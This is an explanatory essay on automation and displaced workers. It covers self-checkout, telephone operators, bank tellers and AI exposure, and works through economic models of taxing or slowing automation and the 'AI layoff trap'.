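Some retailers have decided that self-checkout was not worth keeping. Booths, a British supermarket chain, removed it from most of its shops after customers complained, according to Fortune. TechSpot reports that Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed it from 12,000 shops in 2024. Target has instead limited it to customers with ten items or fewer, which fits the Drexel finding that people mind it most when they have a lot to scan. Madison (2025), in *Shrink Broke Self-Checkout*, argues that the technology was sound but that retailers installed it on a scale that assumed perfect customers and supervision.

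Wegmans, an American supermarket chain, kept its self-checkout machines but, because of losses, withdrew an app that let customers scan goods as they walked around the shop. ECR's 2018 research suggests that such systems are much riskier than fixed machines. Staff rescanned every item in 20,000 randomly chosen baskets from shops where customers carried their own scanners, and found errors in 43% of the baskets. ECR put the net loss at up to 3.88% of sales through these systems. Routine checks, in which staff rescanned only a few items, had found errors in under 3% of baskets, so shops could easily have underestimated the problem for years.

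Despite these reversals, retailers have not generally abandoned self-checkout. In a 2026 survey of 340 retailers that TechSpot cites, 36% planned to invest in it, down seven percentage points from the year before. That is still a large share for a technology this old, and worldwide shipments in 2025 were close to their record.

The chains changed course because stock losses and annoyed customers were costing them money. A chain whose machines work well has no such reason to reconsider, even if its former cashiers are much worse off, because it saves the wages they lose.

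## What happens to workers whose jobs are automated?

People who lose a long-held job usually earn less for years, even when they find another. Most of the evidence comes from factory closures and mass layoffs, because employment records rarely show whether someone lost their job to automation. Workers replaced by a machine may do worse than this evidence suggests, since other employers are probably buying the same machine.

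### What people lose with a job

In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania firms' tax filings to track the earnings of workers who had at least six years' service by 1980 and left between 1980 and 1986, when their firm had shrunk by 30% or more. Five years after these workers left, their annual losses still equaled about 25% of their 1979 earnings.

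The calculation uses the same difference-in-differences method as the South Korean study of self-checkout. Workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 had earned $2,804 a year less in the late 1970s than workers who stayed with one employer throughout. By 1986 they earned $8,008 less. The cost of losing the job is the growth in that gap, about $5,200 a year in 1987 dollars. A simple before-and-after comparison would leave out the pay rises the workers would have had, as well as the earnings they lost before they left, perhaps because a struggling firm had cut their overtime.

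This is partly because long-serving workers have skills that are useful only at one firm. Some also had an employer that paid unusually well, often because of a union, or had accepted low pay when young in return for higher pay later. They lose these advantages when they start again elsewhere. Even those who found a job in the same industry lost a lot.

The 25% estimate could be too low because Jacobson and colleagues left out about a quarter of the displaced workers, who had no recorded earnings in Pennsylvania afterwards. Counting them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. The estimate could also be too high because the workers in the comparison group had kept the same job through a deep recession, while some of the displaced workers would probably have left or lost theirs later anyway.

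*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found smaller losses in Connecticut, starting at more than 30% and still as much as 15% six years later. In both states the losses were concentrated among people who claimed unemployment benefit, and Pennsylvania had unusually many such claimants. Death rates were also higher among Pennsylvanian men who had lost long-held jobs, according to *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009).

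Automation can also hold down the pay of people who keep their jobs. In a 2016 study, the economist Guido Matias Cortes followed American workers in routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, from 1976 to 2007. Those who stayed in routine work had slower wage growth than people who stayed in other jobs. The most able routine workers tended to move up into professional and managerial work, and the least able into manual service jobs. *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing* finds that low-wage workers who lose factory jobs have suffered growing losses over time, partly because more of them have to take service jobs at lower-paying employers.

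### Do cashiers lose as much?

The Pennsylvanian workers were very different from most cashiers. About three-quarters were men, about three-quarters worked in manufacturing, and their median age in 1979 was 37. They also had seniority to lose, unlike a 19-year-old who has worked at a till for eight months. People with such long service made up only about 18% of all Americans who lost their jobs in those years.

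But low-paid workers can lose a lot too. In *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, Rose and Shem-Tov studied people who earned $15 an hour or less and lost their jobs when their firm shrank sharply. They followed 230,000 workers at about 100,000 firms for three years before the job loss and six years after, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The $15 cutoff is in 2020 dollars, equal to roughly $19 in 2025, when the median cashier earned $15.81.

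Six years after losing their jobs, these low-paid workers earned 13% less than they otherwise would have and had lost more than $40,000 in total. Workers who had earned $15 to $30 an hour lost a similar share of their earnings, mainly because their new jobs paid less per hour. The low-paid workers lost mainly because they worked fewer hours or had no job at all, since their hourly wage had little room to fall and a full-time job was hard to replace.

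The study covered only people who worked full-time all year, and only about a third of American cashiers are full-time. A student who works two evenings a week would probably lose much less. Turnover is also high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects roughly one in six cashiers to leave the occupation each year. The most serious losses from self-checkout are therefore likely to fall on a minority of cashiers who work full-time and have done the job for years.

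### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are a close historical parallel to cashiers. Operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in 1920, and automation moved part of the work to the customer. Operators had connected calls by plugging wires into the switchboard. With the new equipment, callers dialled the number themselves.

AT&T, which dominated the industry, made the change city by city. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

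The operators themselves were hard to trace because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with online family trees, in which descendants had already matched women's records. They linked more than 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a fall of about one-third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. The women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less. A government survey at the time found that, of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less.

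Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, while the youngest were more likely to take lower-paid work in restaurants. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out a small fall in employment. The wage data are even less precise and can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

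New tasks explain the new jobs better than productivity gains do. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Doctors and lawyers may have wanted typists all along but been unable to compete with the telephone company for them. Cheaper telephone calls did not create the jobs, since AT&T usually raised its prices after a switch to dial. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Dial telephones were therefore close to "so-so automation", which raises productivity very little.

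In some cities, other employers didn't create enough jobs to replace those lost. After the switch, young women's employment fell in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and there are signs that it recovered less in manufacturing cities, where factories mostly hired men.

The country automated its telephone exchanges slowly. AT&T's local companies opened their first fully automated office in December 1921, two decades after the technology had been demonstrated, according to the Richmond Fed, and the last exchanges switched in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that one reason was that nearly everything else the company did depended on the operators' work. But in any one city, engineers prepared for two or three years and then made the switch in minutes, so the slow national pace did little to help the operators who worked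 there.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines are a common example of automation that did not destroy jobs. The economist James Bessen pointed out that American banks had installed about 400,000 of them by 2010, yet employed at least as many tellers as before. The machines reduced the number of tellers in a typical city branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But this made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities.

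On those figures, the new branches replaced most of the lost jobs, since 13 tellers in each of 143 branches is only 7% fewer than 20 in each of 100. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services. The productivity effect helps explain the new branches, but the United States had also relaxed its legal limits on where banks could open them, so many might have opened even without cash machines.

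The recovery did not last. The number of tellers fell from about 600,000 in 2008 to roughly 350,000 in 2023, as customers began to bank online and on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks but made branches more profitable, while online banking gave customers less reason to visit them.

Tellers had kept their jobs as of 2005 despite cash machines, but that did not mean the occupation was safe. These totals also don't show what happened to individual tellers. Nobody appears to have traced them as Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators.

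### When machines take the junior work

The most experienced telephone operators lost the most, and young women who came later found other work. The opposite can happen when a machine does only the tasks that beginners learn from. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models a career in which people must do junior work before they can do senior work. In the model, machines that replace juniors lower junior pay. They also raise senior pay, because each experienced worker has more cheap help.

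Suppose juniors earn $20,000 a year and seniors $40,000. Under the assumptions of the paper's main example, a machine that does junior work 10% more cheaply lowers junior pay to $18,000 and raises senior pay to about $42,200. Current seniors gain about $2,200 a year, while beginners lose $2,000 a year now and gain about $2,200 a year much later. If a beginner values a dollar of senior pay at 50 cents because it is far off, the whole career is worth about 2% less to them than before.

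Some beginners therefore choose work that needs no experience, which later leaves the economy with fewer experienced people. Total output eventually falls below its level before automation if the machines save only a little money, but it rises if they save enough.

Asriyan and colleagues tested this on industrial robots in the United States. They classed about 21% of the tasks in junior occupations as ones robots could do, compared with 6% in senior occupations. Industries where mostly younger workers did these tasks lost more jobs after 1980 than industries where the tasks were spread more evenly between younger and older workers. An industry where these tasks were one standard deviation more concentrated in junior jobs lost about 10% more of its employment. Its workforce also became older, and pay rose more steeply over a career.

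These results fit the model, but they come from comparing whole industries. The industries where robots threatened young workers' jobs may have been declining for other reasons, such as competition from imports. The model also assumes that people learn by doing the tasks that the machine takes over. This is plausible for an apprentice machinist but less clear for a cashier, who needs only brief training, although a first job can still teach someone to turn up on time and deal with the public.

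In this model, protecting the beginners always makes someone else worse off. A rule that kept the machines out would cost today's senior workers their $2,200.

### Who can adapt

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at GovAI and Brookings, estimated which workers could cope best if AI took their jobs. The analysis began with the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Exposure means that AI could help with a large share of a job's tasks, not that the job is expected to disappear.

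They then scored 356 occupations on four things:

- **Savings.** People with money they can spend quickly can wait for a suitable job.
- **Transferable skills.** The score is higher if a worker's skills are useful in other occupations, especially growing ones.
- **Location.** It is easier to change jobs in densely populated areas.
- **Age.** Among people who lost jobs in the recession of 2007 to 2009, the share who later found work was about 16 percentage points lower at ages 55 to 64 than at ages 35 to 44.

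Of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with an above-average score for ability to adapt, such as software development and law. Another 6.1 million were in occupations in the bottom quarter. If exposure were unrelated to the ability to adapt, the figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million, so these workers are generally better placed than most to adapt.

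But a high score only means someone is likely to cope better than the typical American worker. The Pennsylvania factory workers had been well paid, and they still lost a quarter of their earnings. The scores are also averages for whole occupations, so a 30-year-old programmer in San Francisco gets the same score as a 56-year-old programmer who has spent their career at one small company.

The biggest weakness of the scores is that the evidence behind them comes mostly from local layoffs, after which similar jobs still existed elsewhere. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could mislead if AI reduced demand in many related occupations at once. A lawyer's transferable skills would then help much less, because the other jobs that use them would be disappearing too.

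The 6.1 million are mostly clerical and administrative workers, and 86% of them are women. Many are secretaries. When the telephone exchanges stopped hiring, young women found secretarial jobs because office work was growing, but it is not yet clear which occupation today's secretaries could move into.

### Which harms a slower pace could reduce

Slower adoption can prevent some layoffs, because some workers quit or retire each year anyway. If one cashier in six leaves each year, a chain that stops hiring can reduce its number of cashiers by about 40% in three years without dismissing anyone.

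Eliminating a job through attrition is much harder than turnover rates suggest. AT&T's records put turnover among operators at up to 40% a year. If all operators had been equally likely to leave at that rate, fewer than 1% would have remained after ten years. But in cities that had not automated, about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later, as were about 40% of those over 25. Most of the turnover came from women who stayed briefly, while others made a career of the job. If cashiers are similar, delaying automation by a few years will mainly protect people who were about to leave anyway. A 40-year-old who plans to stay until 65 would need a delay of 25 years.

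Even a shorter delay gives workers more years of wages, but it can make the eventual job loss harder. A cashier who loses the job at 58 instead of 50 has earned eight more years' pay, but then has to look for work at an age when employers are less likely to hire. Skills useful at only one firm lose their value whenever the layoff comes.

Delay can do more good if it moves layoffs out of a recession. Jacobson and colleagues found especially large losses where the local job market was depressed, and automating telephone exchanges reduced young women's employment in the cities where the Great Depression was worst. Laying off the same number of people a few years later, when employers are hiring, could do much less damage.

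Relying on departures also shifts the harm from current workers to people the firm would otherwise have hired. That may be a good tradeoff when other entry-level work is growing, as it was in most of the telephone cities, because a newcomer has less to lose than someone with twenty years in the job. The tradeoff is worse when automation removes the work that beginners learn from. Delaying automation by ten years would let ten more years of beginners gain experience, but later beginners would face the same problem.

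## Why would the speed of automation matter if the end point is the same?

Three economic models give reasons why slowing automation could reduce the harm to workers, rather than only postpone it, even if machines take over the same tasks in the end. Displaced workers often cannot borrow enough to live on until their income recovers. Wages in an automated job can fall faster than people can leave it. And when many people lose their jobs at once, they compete for a limited number of places to retrain.

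### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, describe an economy with two occupations, only one of which firms can automate. When firms automate it, wages fall in that occupation and rise in the other, because the two complement each other. Workers in the automated occupation want to switch but have to wait for an opportunity. They may then spend time unemployed or retraining, and they are permanently less productive in the new occupation because some of their skills don't transfer.

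Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow now and repay later, but lenders often won't lend to someone between jobs. In the main version of the model, they cannot borrow at all.

Suppose a worker who can't borrow has only $20,000 a year to spend while waiting to switch jobs, but will have $40,000 a year to spend in five years. Postponing a machine would raise this worker's pay by $1,000 today and lower it by $1,150 in five years. At 2% interest, $1,150 in five years is worth about $1,040 today, so someone who could borrow freely would reject the delay. But in the model, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to a person who spends half as much. For the worker who can't borrow, $1,000 today is therefore worth about as much as $2,000 in five years, well above the $1,150 lost by postponing the machine.

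A firm deciding whether to install the machine bases its decision on the 2% interest rate and has no reason to consider that the worker needs the money more now than later. This leads firms to automate too soon, because displaced workers lose income early, while the gains from automation tend to come late, after those workers have moved to jobs where they produce more.

Earlier arguments for taxing automation mostly assumed that the government wanted to redistribute income from the winners to the losers. Beraja and Zorzi remove that motive by weighting people's interests so that the government gains nothing from moving income between the two groups. The government still taxes automation, because the tax gives displaced workers more income in the years when they need it most. The case for the tax disappears if workers can borrow freely or switch occupations immediately. If they can switch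 immediately, their income falls once and for all, so they have no later recovery to borrow against.

To estimate the size of the effect, they fitted a more detailed version of the model to the United States from 1980, when 56% of workers were in routine occupations. People in this version have savings and unemployment benefits, but about a third live hand to mouth. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax, and 22 under the best policy. This policy taxes investment in automation at about 5% at first, raises the rate to 6.5% or 7% over a decade, and lowers it to roughly zero by year 25.

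The benefits of slowing automation are modest. For workers who start in the automated occupations, the gain is equivalent to spending 0.80% more throughout their lives, or $320 a year for someone who spends $40,000. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19%, or $76 a year on the same spending, and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, and it stays between 0.19% and 0.29% under the alternative assumptions tested.

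In the 2022 draft of *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the overall gain from slowing automation at about 4%, twenty times the published estimate, and recommended at least halving its speed. The published version fits the model to the wages of American routine workers since 1980, using Cortes's 2016 study. The gain is larger if the gap between routine and other wages widens faster than it did in those data. A technology that spreads faster than past automation could therefore justify a greater slowdown than the published figures suggest.

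Another limit of the model is that its machines raise total consumption by only 5.3% over forty years, so society gives up little by waiting for them. It would probably give up more by delaying a technology that raised productivity further. The model also has no layoffs. Its workers leave because their wage has fallen, whereas in reality low-paid workers who lose their jobs suffer mainly from working fewer hours or being out of work. That difference may not matter much, since a worker with no savings needs to borrow in either case.

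The result also depends on the government being unable to identify displaced workers and pay them enough until their income recovers. If it could do that, it would have no reason to slow automation. Because many tax systems already subsidise investment in machines, the right policy may be to reduce that subsidy for some years rather than to tax automation.

Beraja and Zorzi say their argument suits automated cashiers, industrial robots and self-driving vehicles, because these tend to displace people with little money saved. They think it applies less to AI that works with language, which tends to affect better-paid workers who can borrow more easily. But 6.1 million Americans are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Most are clerical workers, and a lack of savings is one reason they scored low on ability to adapt.

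### Wages that fall before people can leave

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models the labour market as a group of islands, each representing one kind of job. At first, all the islands pay the same wage. Then a machine that can do the work on some of them becomes available, and it gets cheaper every year.

Employers on those islands can choose between a worker and the machine, so the wage cannot stay above the machine's cost. If the machine does an hour's work for $16, the wage falls to $16. A 10% tax on the machine raises both its cost and the wage to $17.60. The government shares the revenue equally among all households.

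People leave the affected islands at a steady rate, and in the long run everyone earns more than before the machine arrived. The tax helps those who have not left yet, but it also leads firms to use less of a technology that makes production cheaper. Unlike the government in the first model, this one cares about inequality, since it values an extra dollar more for a person who has less.

The best tax in any year is a sum of terms, one for each kind of job. Each term has three parts:

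*(total wages in the job ÷ spending on the machines) × (how much more an extra dollar is worth to these workers than to the average person) × (percentage fall in their wage when firms use 1% more machines)*

Suppose the workers' total wages are twice the spending on machines, an extra dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average person, and their wage falls by 0.2% when firms use 1% more machines. Multiplying these gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the workers add 8 percentage points to the tax. If their total wages have halved ten years later and spending on machines has doubled, the ratio of wages to machine spending falls from 2 to 0.5, and they add only 2 points. Once all the workers have left, the tax is zero.

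#### Fitting the model to routine jobs

To find realistic values, Lehr and Restrepo used data on American clerical, sales, production and transport jobs from 1985 to 2007. These jobs made up 37.5% of employment in 1985. They assumed that by 2007 machines could do the automated work 30% more cheaply than people, the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated for industrial robots. From the yearly fall in each occupation's wages, they then inferred how quickly the machines had improved and what share of the jobs the machines had affected.

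The hardest thing to estimate was how easily people could leave routine jobs. By 2007, the incomes of people who had held these jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% behind those of similar workers, a loss about 70% as large as the fall in the relative wage of the jobs themselves. If most people had left quickly, the falling wages would have hurt them less. The large loss therefore implies that few people left, and the model reproduces it if 2.7% leave each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in the same kind of job after ten years, ignoring retirement.

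Because there were no reliable data on how much these workers cut their spending, Lehr and Restrepo tried four assumptions, ranging from workers who spend whatever they earn to workers who can borrow and insure one another. They summarise the results as a temporary tax of 5% to 10%, which also covers their estimates for imports from China. For automation alone, the tax starts between 7% and 16%, depending on the assumption. In the mildest case, it falls from 7% to 2.5% by 2010.

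Without the tax, automation leaves workers in the affected jobs 1% to 3% worse off and everyone else 8% better off. With the tax, the affected workers end up as much as 1% better off than they would be without automation, while everyone else gains one or two percentage points less. These effects are much larger than those in *Inefficient Automation*, but the two are not directly comparable because here the government also values the transfer from richer to poorer workers.

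If workers can save, the best policy is to prevent any automation of these jobs for about five years. This has the same effect as announcing the machines five years in advance, so that people can build up savings and start moving before their wages fall.

#### Taxing machines or inventing them more slowly

Slower technical progress usually would not be good for society, even if it led to the same wage as the tax. Suppose engineers make less progress, so the machine is harder to build and costs $17.60 an hour. The worker's wage is $17.60, just as it was with the tax. But the additional $1.60 now pays for parts and labour that a better design would have saved, whereas under the tax it goes to the government, which gives it back to households.

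Lehr and Restrepo's model supports slowing the use of machines for a while, but not slowing their development. One heading in their slides on *Optimal Gradualism* is "Tax it don't trash it". They estimate that if the machines for routine jobs had improved at half the speed, Americans would have been 0.42% worse off overall, even with no tax on automation.

The tax also has a drawback, because higher wages in a declining job give people less reason to leave it. If workers respond strongly to the higher wages, the government has to phase the tax out sooner, and in some versions it ends up subsidising the machines. The 30% saving is another weak point, since it comes from factory robots but the model also applies it to clerks and sales staff.

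The model also leaves out benefits that firms ignore, such as what others learn from one firm's experience with a new machine. Lehr and Restrepo say their tax should be added to whatever subsidy those benefits would justify, so the net result could still be a subsidy.

### Queues for retraining

In the third model, the problem is that too many people need new work at the same time. The formula behind the S-shaped adoption curve that Levy Yeyati uses is:

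*rate of adoption = κ × a × (1 − a)*

Here *a* is the share of eventual automation that has already happened, and *κ* (kappa) sets the speed. Adoption is fastest when it is half complete.

In a hypothetical town with 100,000 workers, machines will eventually take over 35% of the work. They have already taken over a tenth of that, so 31,500 more people will lose their jobs. On the slower path (*κ* = 0.3), where adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, job losses peak at 2,625 a year. On the faster path (*κ* = 1), where this takes 4.4 years, they peak at 8,750 a year.

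Displaced workers then need to retrain or otherwise qualify for a different job. The number who succeed each year is:

*M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))*

*U* is the number of people waiting, *Z* is the largest number who can complete the move in a year, and *ρ* (rho) is the rate at which each person would complete it if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati uses American training records to set *ρ* at 1.26 a year, so the move would take about nine and a half months on average without a queue. In his main case, *Z* is 2,625 a year for a town of this size.

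With 100 people waiting, 123 a year can complete the move, and the average wait is about ten months. With 5,000 waiting, 2,387 a year can complete it, and the average wait rises to about two years. If the queue doubles to 10,000, only 216 more people get through each year, and the average wait is almost four years.

Workers in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefit or retiring early, and they take it if it seems better than waiting. Leaving is more attractive when the queue is long and when wages are lower in the jobs people are retraining for, as happens when many newcomers arrive together. In the town, about 2,500 displaced workers (8%) leave for good on the slower path, compared with about 8,200 (26%) on the faster path.

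Levy Yeyati adjusted the model to reproduce the 8%, using a January 2024 survey of Americans who had lost a job, so that figure is not a prediction. Respondents gave only one interview, so the survey can't show whether those who had stopped looking for work had left the workforce for good. The model's prediction of 26% starts from the 8% and is uncertain for the same reason.

Because of the queue, employers might also automate at the wrong time. At the peak of the slower path, displacing one more worker costs the other people in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years the worker loses. If the same job disappears five years later, the cost to others is only 0.46 years, partly because the queue is shorter and partly because the model gives less weight to later losses. An employer who ignores this cost may automate at the peak even when waiting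 would be better for society.

#### When faster adoption pays for itself

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of the technology sooner. Before any discounting for time, choosing the 4.4-year path over the 14.6-year path is worth about six additional years of the full productivity gain. Levy Yeyati calculates how large that gain has to be to cover the costs of the faster path:

*break-even gain = (extra cost of people leaving work + extra cost of waiting) ÷ (value of receiving each unit of the gain sooner)*

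If only market output counts, faster adoption is worthwhile when automation raises output per worker by at least 12.0%. This is a one-off rise by the time adoption is complete, not a yearly growth rate. About two-thirds of the threshold comes from people who leave the labour force, and the rest from time spent waiting.

The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2%, because people who leave work gain free time. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58% of the earnings they give up, a figure from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of pay and hours. He assigns no value to time in the queue, since people spend it training or looking for work.

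He compares these thresholds with three estimates of how much AI might add to productivity. The first, 1.4%, is based on the working hours people report saving. The other two come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and are equivalent to 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years. Only the 9.4% estimate is high enough to justify the faster path on welfare grounds, and none is high enough to justify it on market output. But the OECD estimates date from 2024, and AI has since become much more capable, so they may be too low.

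The threshold also depends on how many people can complete the move each year, and not in a simple way.

| Yearly capacity, share of workforce | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Faster adoption is easiest to justify where capacity is ample, because the queue stays fairly short. As capacity shrinks, the threshold rises, but below 1.31% it falls again. At 1.31%, 24% of displaced workers leave for good even on the slower path, compared with 45% on the faster one. With still less capacity, so many people leave on the slower path that speeding up adds less damage. The lower thresholds in the last two rows therefore reflect economies that cope badly with both speeds, not ones that cope well with fast adoption.

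This complicates the advice to build up retraining first and automate faster later. The table supports the view that better retraining raises the best speed of adoption only for economies that start with a capacity of about 1.31% or more, whereas Levy Yeyati argued in a February 2026 draft that it always does. In an economy that starts at 0.44%, tripling capacity raises the welfare threshold from 7.6% to 9.0%. More retraining helps at either speed, but in this economy it helps more on the slower path.

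Levy Yeyati chose a range of capacities to compare their effects and did not measure the actual one, so nobody knows which row describes the United States. A capacity of 2.63% would mean that more than 4 million Americans could complete the move each year. The main federal programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people find new work without it, and the model's capacity is meant to include them. Levy Yeyati also assumed the formula for the queue instead of estimating it, though an alternative formula gives a similar welfare threshold of 7.4%.

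The eventual amount of automation makes more difference. If machines take over 25% of the work instead of 35%, the welfare threshold falls to 3.8%, and if they take over 45%, it rises to 9.9%. The model also leaves out ways automation can create jobs. In the model, demand for workers in the jobs people move to does not grow as the technology spreads, either through higher productivity or through new tasks. If AI created many vacancies, fewer people would give up, and faster adoption would be easier to justify.

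### How long is temporary?

In all three models, the case for slowing automation is temporary. Beraja and Zorzi, like Lehr and Restrepo, find that the best tax on automation in the long run is zero, because by then the workers it was meant to protect have moved or retired, and newcomers have chosen other jobs. Levy Yeyati does not derive a tax. In his February draft, he claimed there was a single best speed, slower than the market's, but in the November version he only compares particular speeds.

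A temporary tax can still last for decades. The tax in *Inefficient Automation* lasts about 25 years. In *Optimal Gradualism*, a tax that begins in 1986 is still about 1% in 2020, even under the assumption that phases it out fastest. A government would have to keep adjusting the tax for a generation, which is very different from a pause of a year or two.

Adding up the results wouldn't give the total benefit of slowing down, because the models include some of the same lost income and none covers all three problems. Lehr and Restrepo mention crowded retraining as a good reason for gradual change but leave it out of their estimates. None of the models includes the sales that other firms lose when displaced workers spend less.

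The argument about retraining queues is very weak for self-checkout. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to lose about 20,000 cashier jobs a year, or roughly one American job in 8,000. The slower of Levy Yeyati's two paths displaces one worker in 38 in its peak year. Self-checkout has also spread more slowly than either path, reaching about a third of American supermarket transactions after forty years. The argument about borrowing applies better to cashiers, because a full-time cashier with no savings who loses their job can be in serious trouble even if nobody else loses one that year.

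## Can competition push firms to automate more than is good for them?

In theory it can. The models of borrowing, wages and retraining explain how rapid automation harms workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the economists Falk and Tsoukalas argue that it can also harm the firms that automate. People who lose their jobs spend less, and a firm that lays them off keeps all the savings while most of the lost sales fall on its competitors. The size of the effect depends mainly on how much income the workers lose and whether other spending makes up for the lost sales. For self-checkout, the effect is almost certainly too small to notice.

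### A worked example

Suppose ten firms compete in one sector, and their workers spend part of their pay on what the sector sells.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Wage for one task | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.30 |
| *λ* (lambda) | Share of workers' income spent in the sector | 0.5 |
| *η* (eta) | Share of lost wages that displaced workers replace, through new jobs or benefits | 0.30 |
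| *k* | Friction, or how steeply the cost of fitting AI into the business rises | 1 |
| *N* | Number of firms | 10 |

Automating a task saves the firm *s = w − c* = 0.70. The displaced worker replaces 30% of the wage and so also loses 0.70. Half of that would have been spent in the sector, so each automated task reduces the sector's demand by *ℓ = λ(1 − η)w* = 0.35. All ten firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only 0.035.

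Firms automate the easiest tasks first. When *k* is 1, fitting AI to the first task costs almost nothing, but by the time a firm has automated half its tasks, the next one costs 0.50. Each firm stops when this cost equals what it gains from the task, which is 0.70 minus its own 0.035 of lost sales:

*share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k = 66.5%*

If the ten firms chose together to earn the highest total profit, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop much earlier:

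*joint optimum = (s − ℓ) ÷ k = 35%*

A tax can close the gap by charging each firm for the sales its competitors lose:

*tax per automated task = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) = 0.315*

The gap grows with the number of competitors. A single firm would automate 35% of its tasks because it would bear the entire loss. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, and a hundred would automate almost 70%. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, rather than in those that one technology company dominates.

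### Why one firm cannot hold back

Suppose each firm starts with a wage bill of $1 million. The table uses the model's profit formula to show how each firm's profit changes compared with no automation.

| What the firms do | One firm's profit | Profit of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| All automate 66.5% | +$12,000 | +$12,000 |
| One holds back to 35% | −$38,000 | +$23,000 |
| All keep to 35% | +$61,000 | +$61,000 |
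| One breaks the agreement and automates 66.5% | +$111,000 | +$50,000 |

A firm that limits its automation alone gives up about $50,000. This preserves roughly $99,000 of profit for the other nine firms, but it cannot collect any of that. If all ten agree to stop at 35%, any one of them can gain about $50,000 by breaking the agreement. Automating more is more profitable for each firm, whatever the others do, so explaining the problem to the firms would not solve it.

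A partial agreement helps a little. If five of the ten firms acted together, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks and earn about $21,000 each, more than the original $12,000. But the five outsiders would earn $36,000 each, and a member could raise its earnings to about $26,000 by leaving, even after the remaining four adjusted their plans. Firms also cannot easily check how much of a competitor's work AI is doing.

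Workers bargaining with their own employer can't close the gap either, unless they win enough severance pay to replace all their lost income. The owners of other firms, who lose sales, have no part in the negotiation.

### The tax and other remedies

In the March 2026 version of *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas claimed that only a Pigouvian tax, which would charge firms for the harm their automation does to others, could remove the excess.

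They argue that a universal basic income would raise spending but not change a firm's decision to automate. Everyone receives the same payment with or without a job, so the next layoff still removes 0.35 of demand. A tax on profit doesn't change the decision either, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit also bears only 80% of any loss. Giving workers a share of profits helps somewhat, since they spend part of it in the sector. But in the example, even giving them all the profit would lower automation only from 66.5% to 63.6%.

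Retraining and wage insurance are different because they replace lost income. If displaced workers recovered all of it, the excess automation would disappear without a tax. That result was already in the March paper's equations, so its summary overstated the case for the tax. Falk and Tsoukalas later softened the claim. By August, the summary, as quoted in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (Ganz, 2026), no longer included the word "only". The version of 21 November says that other remedies "need not eliminate" the excess, which leaves open that they sometimes could.

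The tax also benefits firms only if they get the money back. In the example, each firm would pay about $110,000 and end up $49,000 worse off than without any automation. Refunding the tax equally to all firms would restore the $61,000 gain but leave nothing for the displaced workers. Spending it on the workers instead would help them and reduce the tax needed later, but firms would have good reason to oppose the tax.

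### How much income displaced workers recover

The 30% recovery in the example is much lower than the long-run evidence suggests. After five or six years, the Pennsylvanian workers had recovered about 75% of their earnings, and the low-paid workers in Rose and Shem-Tov's study had recovered 87%. The table shows the example with those figures and with two more optimistic cases.

| Share of income recovered | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Tax per task |
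|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% | 0.315 |
| 75% | 68.8% | 57.5% | 0.113 |
| 87% | 69.4% | 63.5% | 0.059 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 120% | 71% | 80% | −0.09 (a subsidy) |

If we use the low-paid workers' losses, the excess automation falls from 31.5 percentage points to about six. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because competitors would share the benefit of those workers' higher spending. But displaced workers usually lose more in the first years, and recovery could be much worse if AI displaced people in many occupations at once.

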